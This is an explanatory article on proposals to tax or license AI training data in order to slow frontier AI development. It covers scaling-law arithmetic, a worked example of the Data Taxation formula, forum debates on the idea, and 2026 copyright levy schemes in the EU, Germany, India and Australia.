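# Taxing or licensing training data to slow frontier AI: the proposals, their economics and the limited supply of web text

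## How language models use text, and why data might serve as a brake

A training-data tax is a proposed charge on the text that companies use to build AI models. Most disputes about paying for this text concern fairness to the people who wrote it, but a smaller group of writers on AI policy want a charge because they expect it to make the most capable models more expensive to build and so slow AI development. The state could impose a tax that rises with the amount of data used, or require developers to buy licences from authors and publishers.

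People who want to slow AI development worry about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. They fear that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, before anyone can reliably control it. Others oppose slowing down because it would also delay the benefits. Forecasts for very fast AI progress range from the end of most cancers to human extinction, according to a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI.

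### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for its model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The usual rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words per token.

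A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities it outputs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, though it uses only 49 billion for each token.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Because the next token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and almost any writing can be used. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need nearly 190,000 years to read it all.

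A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing a document but not much use as an assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. For V4, DeepSeek first made specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist trained on good examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to a score. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs, which is called distillation. Much of the material for post-training is not scraped prose. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes using models to write the practice tasks, build the software environments around them and check the results. A charge on web text would therefore fall mainly on pretraining.

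### Why web text has cost almost nothing

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. Many developers hardly need to crawl because Common Crawl, an American nonprofit founded in 2007, offers a free archive of more than 10 petabytes. It adds a new crawl about once a month, usually of more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. The archive also supplied most of GPT-3's training tokens. Developers with their own crawlers can use it too. When DeepSeek noticed that its crawler was missing pages rich in images, it restarted the crawler from Common Crawl.

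The people who wrote the pages mostly get nothing, although some publishers and platforms have negotiated licensing deals. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, call the writers' labour an overlooked and "seldom paid" expense. Even text that readers pay for has reached developers free of charge. An investigation by *The Atlantic* in November 2025 found millions of paywalled news articles in Common Crawl's archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl's website had said that it does not go behind paywalls.

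Scraped text has had a price close to zero, but data as a whole is not cheap. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning.

That price depends partly on unsettled law. American developers argue that training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the courts had not decided whether they are right as of November 2026. In the first appeals court ruling, in September 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a startup, had infringed copyright by building a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). But the judges made clear that the case did not involve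 generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so a company that trains a large language model still cannot tell from the ruling what it owes.

### What more text does for a model

Researchers measure the success of pretraining by the loss, which is lower for better models. They take text that the model has not seen, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln p over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

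Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. They also found that adding parameters while holding data fixed, or the reverse, brings diminishing returns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call formulas of this kind scaling laws:

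L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

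The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the data for 240 training runs off one of its graphs and fitted the formula again. They traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The uncertainty on B is more than half of B itself, so the calculations below illustrate the shape of the law and are not precise forecasts.

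A companion formula gives the compute, C, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6ND

For every token in training, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. Developers therefore pay for computing even when the text is free, and doubling the text without changing the model's size doubles that bill.

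Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by comparing Gopher, an existing large model, with Chinchilla, a model they built using about the same compute. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The penalties in this table follow from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
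|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. Although the gap is only 0.026, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, by more than seven percentage points on a well-known exam of general knowledge.

Each halving of D raises the data penalty by about 29%. If Chinchilla's developers had been able to get only half as much text, the penalty would have risen from 0.075 to 0.097, increasing the loss by 0.022, nearly the whole of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Doubling the text would have lowered the loss by only about 0.017. More text always lowers the loss in this formula, but each further token does less than the one before, and no amount of text removes the size penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls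 a model capacity-limited if it has too few parameters for its data, and data-limited if it has too little data for its parameters.

The law also made text look scarcer. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with 100 times more compute should put nearly all of it into a bigger model and use only about 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, which means ten times more text for the same increase in compute. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. Many developers now deliberately go far past 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

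The formula was fitted to a certain range of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem. It describes only pretraining. It counts all tokens equally, although good text helps a model more than bad text does. It also assumes that the model sees each token once. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, think this assumption is failing because compute is growing faster than the supply of good human text.

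### Why someone might pick data

A developer can build a better model with more compute, more or better data, or better methods, such as a new model design or training procedure. Methods are the hardest of these to charge for because they are ideas, which spread through papers and through employees who change jobs.

Compute is a more common target than data. It needs specialised chips and large buildings, which inspectors can find. For instance, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap.

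*Data Taxation*, which Joshua Sammet and William Wale wrote for a hackathon on ways to slow progress towards AGI, proposes taxing data. Their main reason was that large language models differ from earlier, narrower AI in using huge quantities of text, so a tax on data might burden the models they feared and spare the rest. A tax on data alone would also hit medical imaging and genomics, which use vast datasets, so their formula multiplies the amount of data by the number of parameters. They also hoped for allies among artists angry about scraping and workers afraid for their jobs. The scaling law is another argument for taxing data. If parameters and text have to grow together, a developer who cannot afford the text gets less out of its chips, and the supply of human writing cannot be increased on demand.

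Limits on data would be hard to enforce because text is easy to copy and hide. One reader of *Data Taxation* replied that rules on compute seemed more enforceable because data centres are so centralised. Data is also hard to separate from methods. The Epoch AI essay argues that better data might explain most of the fall in the compute a given ability requires, which researchers often credit to "algorithmic progress". If so, data matters even more than token counts suggest, but the improvement may come from how developers select and rewrite text, which a charge per token would not capture.

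### Corrective taxes and licence fees

A tax of this kind charges people for the harm they cause to others. A motorist, for example, pays for fuel but not for the harm that the exhaust does to people nearby. Suppose that harm comes to 20 cents a kilometre. A motorist will still make a drive that is worth 10 cents a kilometre to them after paying for fuel, which leaves society as a whole 10 cents a kilometre worse off. A tax of 20 cents a kilometre would stop that drive but not drives worth more than 20 cents. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax works on the same principle.

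Zvi Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to AI in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. He would tax training runs at a rate that rises faster than the model size, compute and data involved, to push developers towards smaller and less dangerous models. The harm is a risk of catastrophe that the developer imposes on everyone else, which is much harder to price than the harm from exhaust.

Even if a licence fee and a tax cost the developer the same amount, the fee goes to a rights holder in exchange for permission to use a work, while the tax goes to the state and buys no permission. Sammet and Wale would spend the revenue from their tax on social programmes, not on individual creators. A legislature can set a tax as high as it thinks necessary to discourage training, whereas a publisher selling licences wants developers to buy them. If American courts decide that training is fair use, developers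 will not need licences for the works that the ruling covers, but they would still owe the tax.

Some plans combine a tax with a licence. *The AI Dividend*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes that large technology companies pay into a fund that sends money to every American, in return for a licence to train on public data. The payments would be based on what their models generate, not on how much text the models were trained on.

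## The proposals to slow AI by charging for data

Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a tax on data as one of two major ideas for taxing AI that "have been around for 15 years or more". The proposals to use a charge on data to slow down large language models are more recent, and most date from 2022 and 2023. They appeared as short posts, the most detailed of which takes about twelve minutes to read, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where many readers worry about the risks of AI.

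### Lawsuits, a tax and a data cartel

In 2022 a LessWrong contributor asked, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?* People worried about AI often say that faster gains in ability leave less time for safety research. The contributor reasoned that if developers needed licences for their training data, they would have far less of it and their models would be less capable. The contributor proposed funding lawsuits to bring this about, as the investor Peter Thiel had done against Gawker, a gossip site that went bankrupt in 2016. Artists were already angry that OpenAI had trained DALL-E 2, an image generator, on their pictures, and with enough money they might win a precedent that required developers to license their training data.

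Unlike a tax, which leaves every page available at a price, a licensing rule would require developers to find the owner of each page and reach an agreement. For billions of pages this may be impossible at any price, so much of the slowdown would come from text that nobody could license in practice. A collective licence, in which one body grants permission for many owners at once, would remove much of that effect.

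Readers of the question had doubts. One expected American courts to find training "transformative", meaning that it makes something new from the copied work, which supports a fair use defence. That reader thought campaigners would do better to seek new regulation, and warned that a licensing rule would favour giant companies that could afford data and countries with little respect for the law. Another wanted anyone who favoured a ban to argue for one openly. A third worried that a shortage of text would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which the reader considered more dangerous.

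On 10 December 2022, thehalliard (2022) raised much the same idea in another forum question, *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data*, imagining a law that would stop anyone scraping the internet from collecting the data of people who had refused consent.

A reader replied that website owners could already refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a site. But compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a law would have given those refusals more force.

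The idea of a tax followed in spring 2023. Per Ivar Friborg wrote *Data Taxation* with Sammet and Wale and entered it in *AI Governance*, an Apart Research hackathon. He posted it to the EA Forum on 11 April, according to an index of posts on *Slowing down AI*.

In *OPEC for a slow AGI takeoff*, a forum user called vyrax proposed stronger data protection laws, under which people could sue if a chatbot's output had any connection to what they had written, and a cartel that would make developers pay for training data. The cartel was modelled on OPEC, a group of oil-producing countries, which showed in 1973 that sellers acting together could quadruple a price within months. One weakness of the comparison is that a few countries controlled much of the world's oil, whereas millions of people own the text on the web, and each of them could undercut the cartel.

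In September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, again proposed going to court, in a plan he had drafted for a funder. He argued that new laws might take a year or two, but that creators could enforce existing ones immediately if someone paid their legal costs. Creators had already filed six class actions in the United States. Ellen wanted to prepare a case in the European Union, where he thought the law was on their side. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so his case relied on the condition that this exception must not prejudice the legitimate interests of rights holders.

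Ellen hoped the case would become a template for others, including suits over the treatment of data workers and over pollution from computing. He compared the approach to the Sierra Club's campaign against American coal plants, in which it sued plant after plant over whatever violations it could find. Critics replied that lost cases can set bad precedents, which Ellen conceded. They also said that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies.

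### How the tax formula works

Of these proposals, only *Data Taxation* includes a formula. It first defines a fee, Φ, for a model with P parameters and D bytes of training data:

Φ(P, D) = max[f₁(P) × f₂(D) × γ − cap, 0]

The tax on a round of training is the fee for the model afterwards minus the fee for the model before:

Tax = Φ(P, D_f) − Φ(P, D_i)

The terms have these meanings:

- P is the number of parameters in the final model.
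- D_i is the data behind the model at the start of the round, and D_f is the data behind it at the end. For a model trained from scratch, D_i is zero.
- f₁ and f₂ are functions that set how steeply the fee rises with parameters and data. In the basic version both are linear, so doubling either one doubles the fee before the cap.
- γ is the tax rate. It varies by type of data, and should be lower for images than for text because images take up more bytes.
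- The cap, despite its name, is an exemption and not a ceiling. The state subtracts it from the fee, and a developer whose fee is below it pays nothing.

Sammet and Wale define D_f as the data used in the current round, but the formula works only if D_f is the total used in all rounds so far. Otherwise, a developer who trained a model on 40 terabytes and later added 5 would owe a negative amount.

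The subtraction stops developers from avoiding tax by training in stages. Suppose the tax on a model trained on 45 TB is $1 billion, with linear functions and no exemption. A developer who uses 30 TB first and 15 TB later pays $667 million and then $333 million, which is the same total. A steeper function of data would also give the same total, provided that the tax office knew how much data went into the earlier stage. With a linear function, the office can just charge for the new data, but if there is an exemption, it also has to know how much of the exemption the developer has already used.

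A developer might also alter one parameter of a trained model and call the result new, so the proposal counts a model as new only if its parameters start out identical or random. A developer could still use distillation, starting from random parameters and training on an old model's outputs, and pay for those outputs but not for the text behind the old model. Companies would also owe nothing for models they had already trained, which Friborg and his co-authors admit would give firms such as OpenAI an advantage over newcomers.

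They considered steeper functions, such as squares and exponentials, which would cost little for small models and make large ones unaffordable. They preferred a linear fee because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. Suppose regulators set a fee of $1 trillion for a model big enough to be AGI, and researchers then find a way to build AGI with half the parameters. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, still more than almost anyone could pay, but an exponential fee might fall to $1 million.

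Another suggestion was to exempt models below a certain number of parameters. If the threshold were 10 billion, the state could charge the developer of an 11-billion-parameter model for only the 1 billion parameters above it, or for all 11 billion. Charging for all 11 billion would encourage developers to keep their models just below the threshold.

### What developers would have paid

To show how the formula works, Sammet and Wale chose a tax of $1 billion on ChatGPT, using figures for GPT-3: 175 billion parameters and 45 TB of text. They set the exemption to zero and solved for the rate:

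γ = $1,000,000,000 / (175 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹²) ≈ $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter-byte

They put the tax at 200 times the cost of the training run, which implies that the run cost about $5 million. They then applied the same rate to a model that detects skin cancer in photographs with 84% accuracy. It has 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of training data, so its developers would owe 73 cents.

The 45 TB figure comes from a blog post and is larger than the amount of text GPT-3 learned from. OpenAI reported that its Common Crawl download was 45 TB compressed before filtering and 570 GB after. Using the filtered size cuts the bill from $1 billion to about $13 million. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, and a token of English is about four bytes, so the model processed about 1.2 TB of uncompressed text. On that basis the bill is $27 million. A tax per byte would need rules on filtering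 and compression, since developers can compress a file without removing any text.

If the aim is still to charge $1 billion for GPT-3, the rate has to rise to about $4.76 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly 38 times the original. The table applies both rates to the skin cancer model and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 132 TB. DeepSeek's bill also depends on whether the state counts all 1.6 trillion parameters or only the 49 billion that the model uses for each token.

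| Data assumed for GPT-3 | Rate per parameter-byte | Skin cancer model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 TB, raw download | $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $0.73 | $27 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 1.2 TB, text processed in training | $4.76 × 10⁻¹⁵ | $27 | $1 trillion | $31 billion |

The lower row is the fairer comparison because it measures both language models by the text they processed. At either rate, the skin cancer model owes almost nothing, as its defenders would want. But the bill for DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranges from less than $1 billion to $1 trillion, depending on two definitions that *Data Taxation* leaves unsettled. It describes P in one place as the parameters in the final model and in another as the parameters updated during training, and neither description was written with models like DeepSeek's in mind.

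### Why this is nearly a tax on compute

Multiplying parameters by data gives almost the same quantity as the compute formula, C ≈ 6ND. There N is the tax formula's P, and D counts tokens instead of bytes. At four bytes per token, the number of parameter-bytes is 4ND, or two thirds of C. With linear functions and no exemption, the tax is therefore:

Tax ≈ ⅔ × γ × C

Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At the higher rate in the table, the state would collect $1 billion, or about $3.17 per 10¹⁵ operations.

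The two taxes would charge different amounts in some cases. Compute depends on the parameters a model uses for each token, so if both taxes were set to charge GPT-3 the same amount, a tax on all parameters would charge DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 33 times as much as a compute tax would. That would discourage designs that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Training four times on the same terabyte takes four times the compute of a single pass, but the dataset is still one terabyte. The formula uses the size of the dataset, but the enforcement plan relies on chip logs of how much data was processed, which would count every pass. In reinforcement learning, developers can use a great deal of compute on text that the model writes for itself, and that text may or may not count as data.

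Friborg and his co-authors brought parameters into the charge to spare narrower AI, which made it close to a compute tax. An inspector who can read the chips' logs could count operations directly and avoid the arguments over bytes, compression and types of data. The case for calling it a data tax is therefore mostly political, because artists and writers have a reason to support a charge on data that they may not have for a charge on compute.

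### A tax that rises faster than the training run

Mowshowitz arrived at his tax on training runs by criticizing a proposal from Brian Slesinsky, who had suggested a small tax on each request a program sends to a language model. Slesinsky wanted to discourage people from leaving models running in loops without supervision. Mowshowitz thought this would backfire. A flat tax per request makes it expensive to send many requests to a small model, so users would pack more into each request and developers would build the most powerful model they could, to make each request worth the tax. The tax would also fall on everyday use, which he considered fairly safe, and not on training.

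He preferred a rising tax on training runs partly because runs are easier to find than individual calls to a model. If the authorities miss a run, they can still ask whether anyone paid the tax once the model is in use. He also raised the possibility of taxing chips, which would help the state track them.

Mowshowitz gave no formula for the rising rate, but suppose the tax grows with compute to the power of 1.5. A run ten times larger would then owe about 32 times as much tax. This would burden frontier developers most, but it would also encourage them to split up their training runs, because ten runs of one tenth the size would together owe only about 32% of the tax on one large run. The state would have to add up the stages of training, as the data tax does, and also catch developers who train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards, a workaround that one reader of *Data Taxation*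 suggested.

Better training methods would also erode a tax with a rising rate faster than a linear one. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the compute, the linear tax on training a model with that ability falls by 50% and the rising-rate tax by 65%. But developers who use the savings for a larger run would face higher rates again, so the steeper tax may still do more to restrain those trying to build the most capable model.

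### The argument the proposals share

The proposals differ in who would collect the money and how, but the case for slowing AI by charging for data depends on five premises:

1. Training on more text is an important cause of progress at the frontier.
2. A charge would make developers train on less text than they otherwise would.
3. Developers could not cheaply replace the text they gave up.
4. The charge would reach everyone able to advance the frontier.
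5. Slower progress would lower the risk of catastrophe.

Sammet and Wale support the first premise by citing the size of GPT-3's dataset and the amount of data human senses take in, about 120 gigabytes a day. They infer that any general AI will probably need vast amounts of data. The human comparison is weak support for a charge on text, since most of what people take in is not text, and children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

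The second premise depends on the size of the charge. A tax of 200 times the cost of training would stop almost any run, but if the state applied the original rate to the text GPT-3 actually processed, the tax would be only about five times the cost. The LessWrong contributor's argument depends less on a particular price, because a licensing rule could make much of the text entirely unavailable.

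Vyrax addressed the third premise most directly, predicting that developers short of data would have to find "smarter and better ways" to build models, which would take a long time. The premise matters much more for licences than for the data tax, because a developer can avoid licence fees by switching to out-of-copyright or model-written text. The tax depends on the number of bytes, regardless of who or what wrote them, so switching would not reduce the tax unless the state set a lower rate for synthetic text.

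Several readers of the LessWrong question rejected the fourth premise because they expected a rule in one country to give the lead to developers elsewhere. Friborg and his co-authors suggested that an international body, perhaps under the United Nations, oversee the tax. One of their readers objected that even a worldwide charge might be poorly targeted if most of the danger comes from the first developer to reach a new level of ability.

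Barnett (2022) replied to the fifth premise in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, before anyone had published the tax proposal. Barnett accepted that delay could be useful in itself but argued that the method of delay affects what kind of AI people build. If data were scarce, developers would keep advancing through compute and better algorithms. If copyright law limited them to public-domain works, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and safety researchers might lose data they needed. Bad rules could also be hard to replace, and lifting them suddenly could cause a burst of progress.

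John Maxwell, replying to Barnett, thought that a safety method which fails without the whole internet is probably not good enough. He suggested that companies pay a licence fee to any artist in their training data who signs up for one, and that the same should apply to language models. This would reduce the profits from AI and so the incentive to advance it, while leaving the data available. Barnett was not persuaded that the amount of data was irrelevant to safety. He leaned towards thinking that losing 98% of it would not decide whether researchers succeed, though he had low confidence in this, and he saw no reason to expect an arbitrary restriction to help.

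## Taxes, licences and levies: what each one charges for

A charge can discourage developers from training on more text only if it rises with the amount of text they use. Several schemes that governments and companies debated in 2026 would make AI developers pay for the writing used to train their models, but the amount would depend on sales or on what users do with the finished model.

### Five instruments and one test

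A tax per token is the simplest form of data tax. The state charges a fixed amount for each token in the training data. Sammet and Wale's formula is similar but also multiplies by the number of parameters.

With individual licences, the developer agrees a price with each rights holder, who is free to refuse. A statutory licence removes that freedom by permitting the use of a whole class of works for a fee set by a public body. American internet radio stations can play recordings on these terms.

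A revenue levy takes a percentage of a company's sales and pays it into a common fund. A state can also tax computing. A compute tax charges for the operations a developer performs in training, and a use tax charges for the tokens that customers send to and receive from the finished model.

One way to compare these instruments is to ask how much more a developer pays if it doubles its training data. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and sells $10 billion of access to it in a year. Each charge initially comes to $100 million, equivalent to a tax of $10 per million tokens or a levy of 1% of revenue. The company then trains a new model of the same size on 20 trillion tokens, and its sales stay the same.

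| Instrument | What sets the bill | Bill after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per token | Tokens in the training data | $200 million |
| Individual licences | Works used and the price each owner asks | About $200 million if the new text costs as much as the old |
| Statutory licence, fee per work or token | Works or tokens used | About $200 million |
| Statutory licence, fee as a share of revenue | Sales | $100 million |
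| Revenue levy | Sales | $100 million |
| Compute tax | Parameters multiplied by tokens | $200 million |
| Use tax | Tokens that customers send and receive | $100 million |

The result for individual licences is the least certain. A developer would probably start with the text that is cheapest for its quality, so the second 10 trillion tokens could cost far more than the first. But if the developer can find enough out-of-copyright text, the second 10 trillion would carry no fees.

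Doubling the training text doubles a compute tax only if the model stays the same size. A company that also halves the number of parameters pays the same tax as before. A compute tax therefore discourages large training runs but leaves developers free to use more text and fewer parameters for a given amount of compute.

A revenue levy takes a little from a developer whose extra text leads to higher sales. Suppose training on a second 10 trillion tokens costs $400 million in computing and raises sales by $500 million. A 1% levy on those sales is $5 million, which cuts the company's gain from $100 million to $95 million. The levy would stop the project only if the extra computing cost between $495 million and $500 million, when the company would have gained at most $5 million without the levy.

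### What developers can do without a licence

The effect of a new charge also depends on what developers already have to pay. US courts had still not settled in November 2026 whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, although two federal judges in San Francisco had sided with developers in June 2025, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win.

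Anthropic later settled the authors' case for $1.5 billion, according to AFP. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer must obtain its copy of a book lawfully but owes nothing more for training on it.

Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns and other information, unless the rights holder opts out. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers the training of generative models. Robert Staats, a managing director of VG WORT, which collects royalties for German writers, argues that either way, developers need a licence for works whose owners have opted out. He expects opting out to become standard in most creative fields.

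*Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI before the EU's highest court, concerns a Hungarian publisher's objection to the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, advises the court but does not bind it. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He concluded that training involves copying protected works, so a developer needs either a licence or an exception. The structure of his argument suggests that the text-mining exception applies.

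In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held, in a case against OpenAI, that the exception does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. In a later case against the music generator Suno, the same court applied American law to training that took place in the United States. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, cites that decision as a reason why rules on training alone are not enough (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). If other courts agree, a European author's opt-out may do little to stop a company that trains in California.

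### Paying a levy to end the opt-out

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is reviewing these rules. In May 2026 it asked for evidence on how to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI companies to obtain protected content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. A more detailed consultation, which ran from 29 September to 3 November, also covered piracy of live events, payments to musicians and copyright in scientific research, according to the Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*.

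Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, had already suggested a way to pursue both of the Commission's aims in March. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. He wrote that American and Chinese developers train under permissive copyright rules, while European ones face a fragmented system whose opt-out has proved "unworkable in practice".

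Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that the company had in mind a levy of 1 to 1.5% of revenue. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) mentions a report of 1 to 5%, which Mistral did not confirm. The money would go into a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. In return, developers would no longer be liable for training on publicly accessible web material. At 1.5%, a company with $2 billion of European revenue would pay $30 million a year.

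Open Future, a digital policy think tank, published a more detailed version on 10 November as its contribution to the consultation. It consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licensing cannot cover most of the content in training data. The largest developers make deals with the largest rights holders, which leaves out small creators and small AI companies.

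A company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would owe a percentage of its EU revenue from that access. The think tank does not specify the rate. Researchers would owe nothing, and neither would developers who release models under open-source licences, until someone sells access to the model.

Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, bodies that gather royalties for many owners and share them out. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share that they could not sign away. A fixed portion would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

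In exchange, owners of publicly available content would lose their right under Article 4 to opt out of training. Developers could then use more text. At present, a developer that respects opt-outs has to exclude the pages they cover or negotiate to use them. Under the levy, it would owe the same percentage of its sales whether or not it used those pages, so an extra token would cost only the computing needed to train on it.

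If owners have reserved a fifth of the text that a developer wants, ending the opt-out would increase the developer's supply by a quarter. Under the refitted scaling law, the part of the loss due to limited data would then fall by about 8%. The risk of being sued for damages also gives developers some reason to avoid protected text even when nobody charges for it, so a levy of this kind could speed up training by removing that risk.

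How much difference this makes depends on how many developers respect opt-outs now. Those that ignore them, or train in the United States on the assumption that fair use protects them, already have the text. They would gain legal protection in Europe but few new tokens. The scheme might also shrink the supply of open text if it led many publishers to put up paywalls. Open Future would leave paywalled pages outside the scheme so that their owners could still sell licences, which would give publishers who wanted more than a share of the fund a reason to put up a paywall.

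Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy that would not give individual copyright owners a new right to payment. The nonprofit, known for its free copyright licences, wants the money to support open information in general.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, with no right for owners to opt out. Developers that made money from their models would pay a central body a share of their worldwide revenue from those models, at a rate set by another government-appointed committee. Because the fee would depend on revenue, doubling the training data would not directly increase it.

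### Germany's charge on output and Australia's search for a deal

Germany's government wants AI companies to pay when their systems produce text, music or video that competes with human work. The news agency dpa reported this on 27 November 2026 from the government's unpublished response to the Commission's consultation. Hubig, who had outlined the idea earlier that month, said that the payment should not depend on whether anyone can recognise a particular work in the output, and that EU law applies to content produced in the EU wherever the company trained the model. Cornelißen notes that German collecting societies called for output-based payments before the government did, and that they would keep part of the new money to cover their costs.

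The money would go only to rights holders who let developers train on their works for free. Other rights holders could still opt out, more easily than now, and negotiate licences. Companies that offer models in the EU would have to prove that they comply with its copyright law.

This proposal combines a charge on output with individual licences. A developer cannot reduce the charge by training on less text, but its licence costs rise with the amount of reserved text it uses. The balance between the two depends on whether owners join the scheme or opt out. A novelist with no prospect of a deal with an AI company gains nothing by opting out and might gain a little by joining. If many such owners join, developers will have more free text than before. Large publishers may prefer to keep selling licences.

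The government has not said how it would calculate the payment or which content would count as competing. An AI-written advertisement probably competes with human work, but it is less clear whether computer code does. A justice ministry spokesman did not explain how Germany would enforce the plan against Chinese companies, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Berlin will KI-Anbieter für Verwertung zahlen lassen*. The government also warned that new rules could make foundation models (the large general models on which other products are built) more expensive or harder to get. It described this as something to avoid, but supporters of a slowdown might welcome it.

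On 20 November, 14 EU states, including France, Poland and Spain, backed a German initiative urging the Commission to propose a law quickly. The Commission plans to present a package that touches on copyright in the second quarter of 2027, and member states and the European Parliament will then have to negotiate over it.

Australian copyright law is stricter than the EU's, and AI companies cannot legally train on local content without permission. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) describes what the companies offered in exchange for a text and data mining exception. They would make yearly, subscription-style payments into a fund for creators and invest tens of billions in data centres. Josephine Johnston, head of the Copyright Agency, objected that a fund would leave creators dependent on future governments' priorities and the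 technology industry's generosity.

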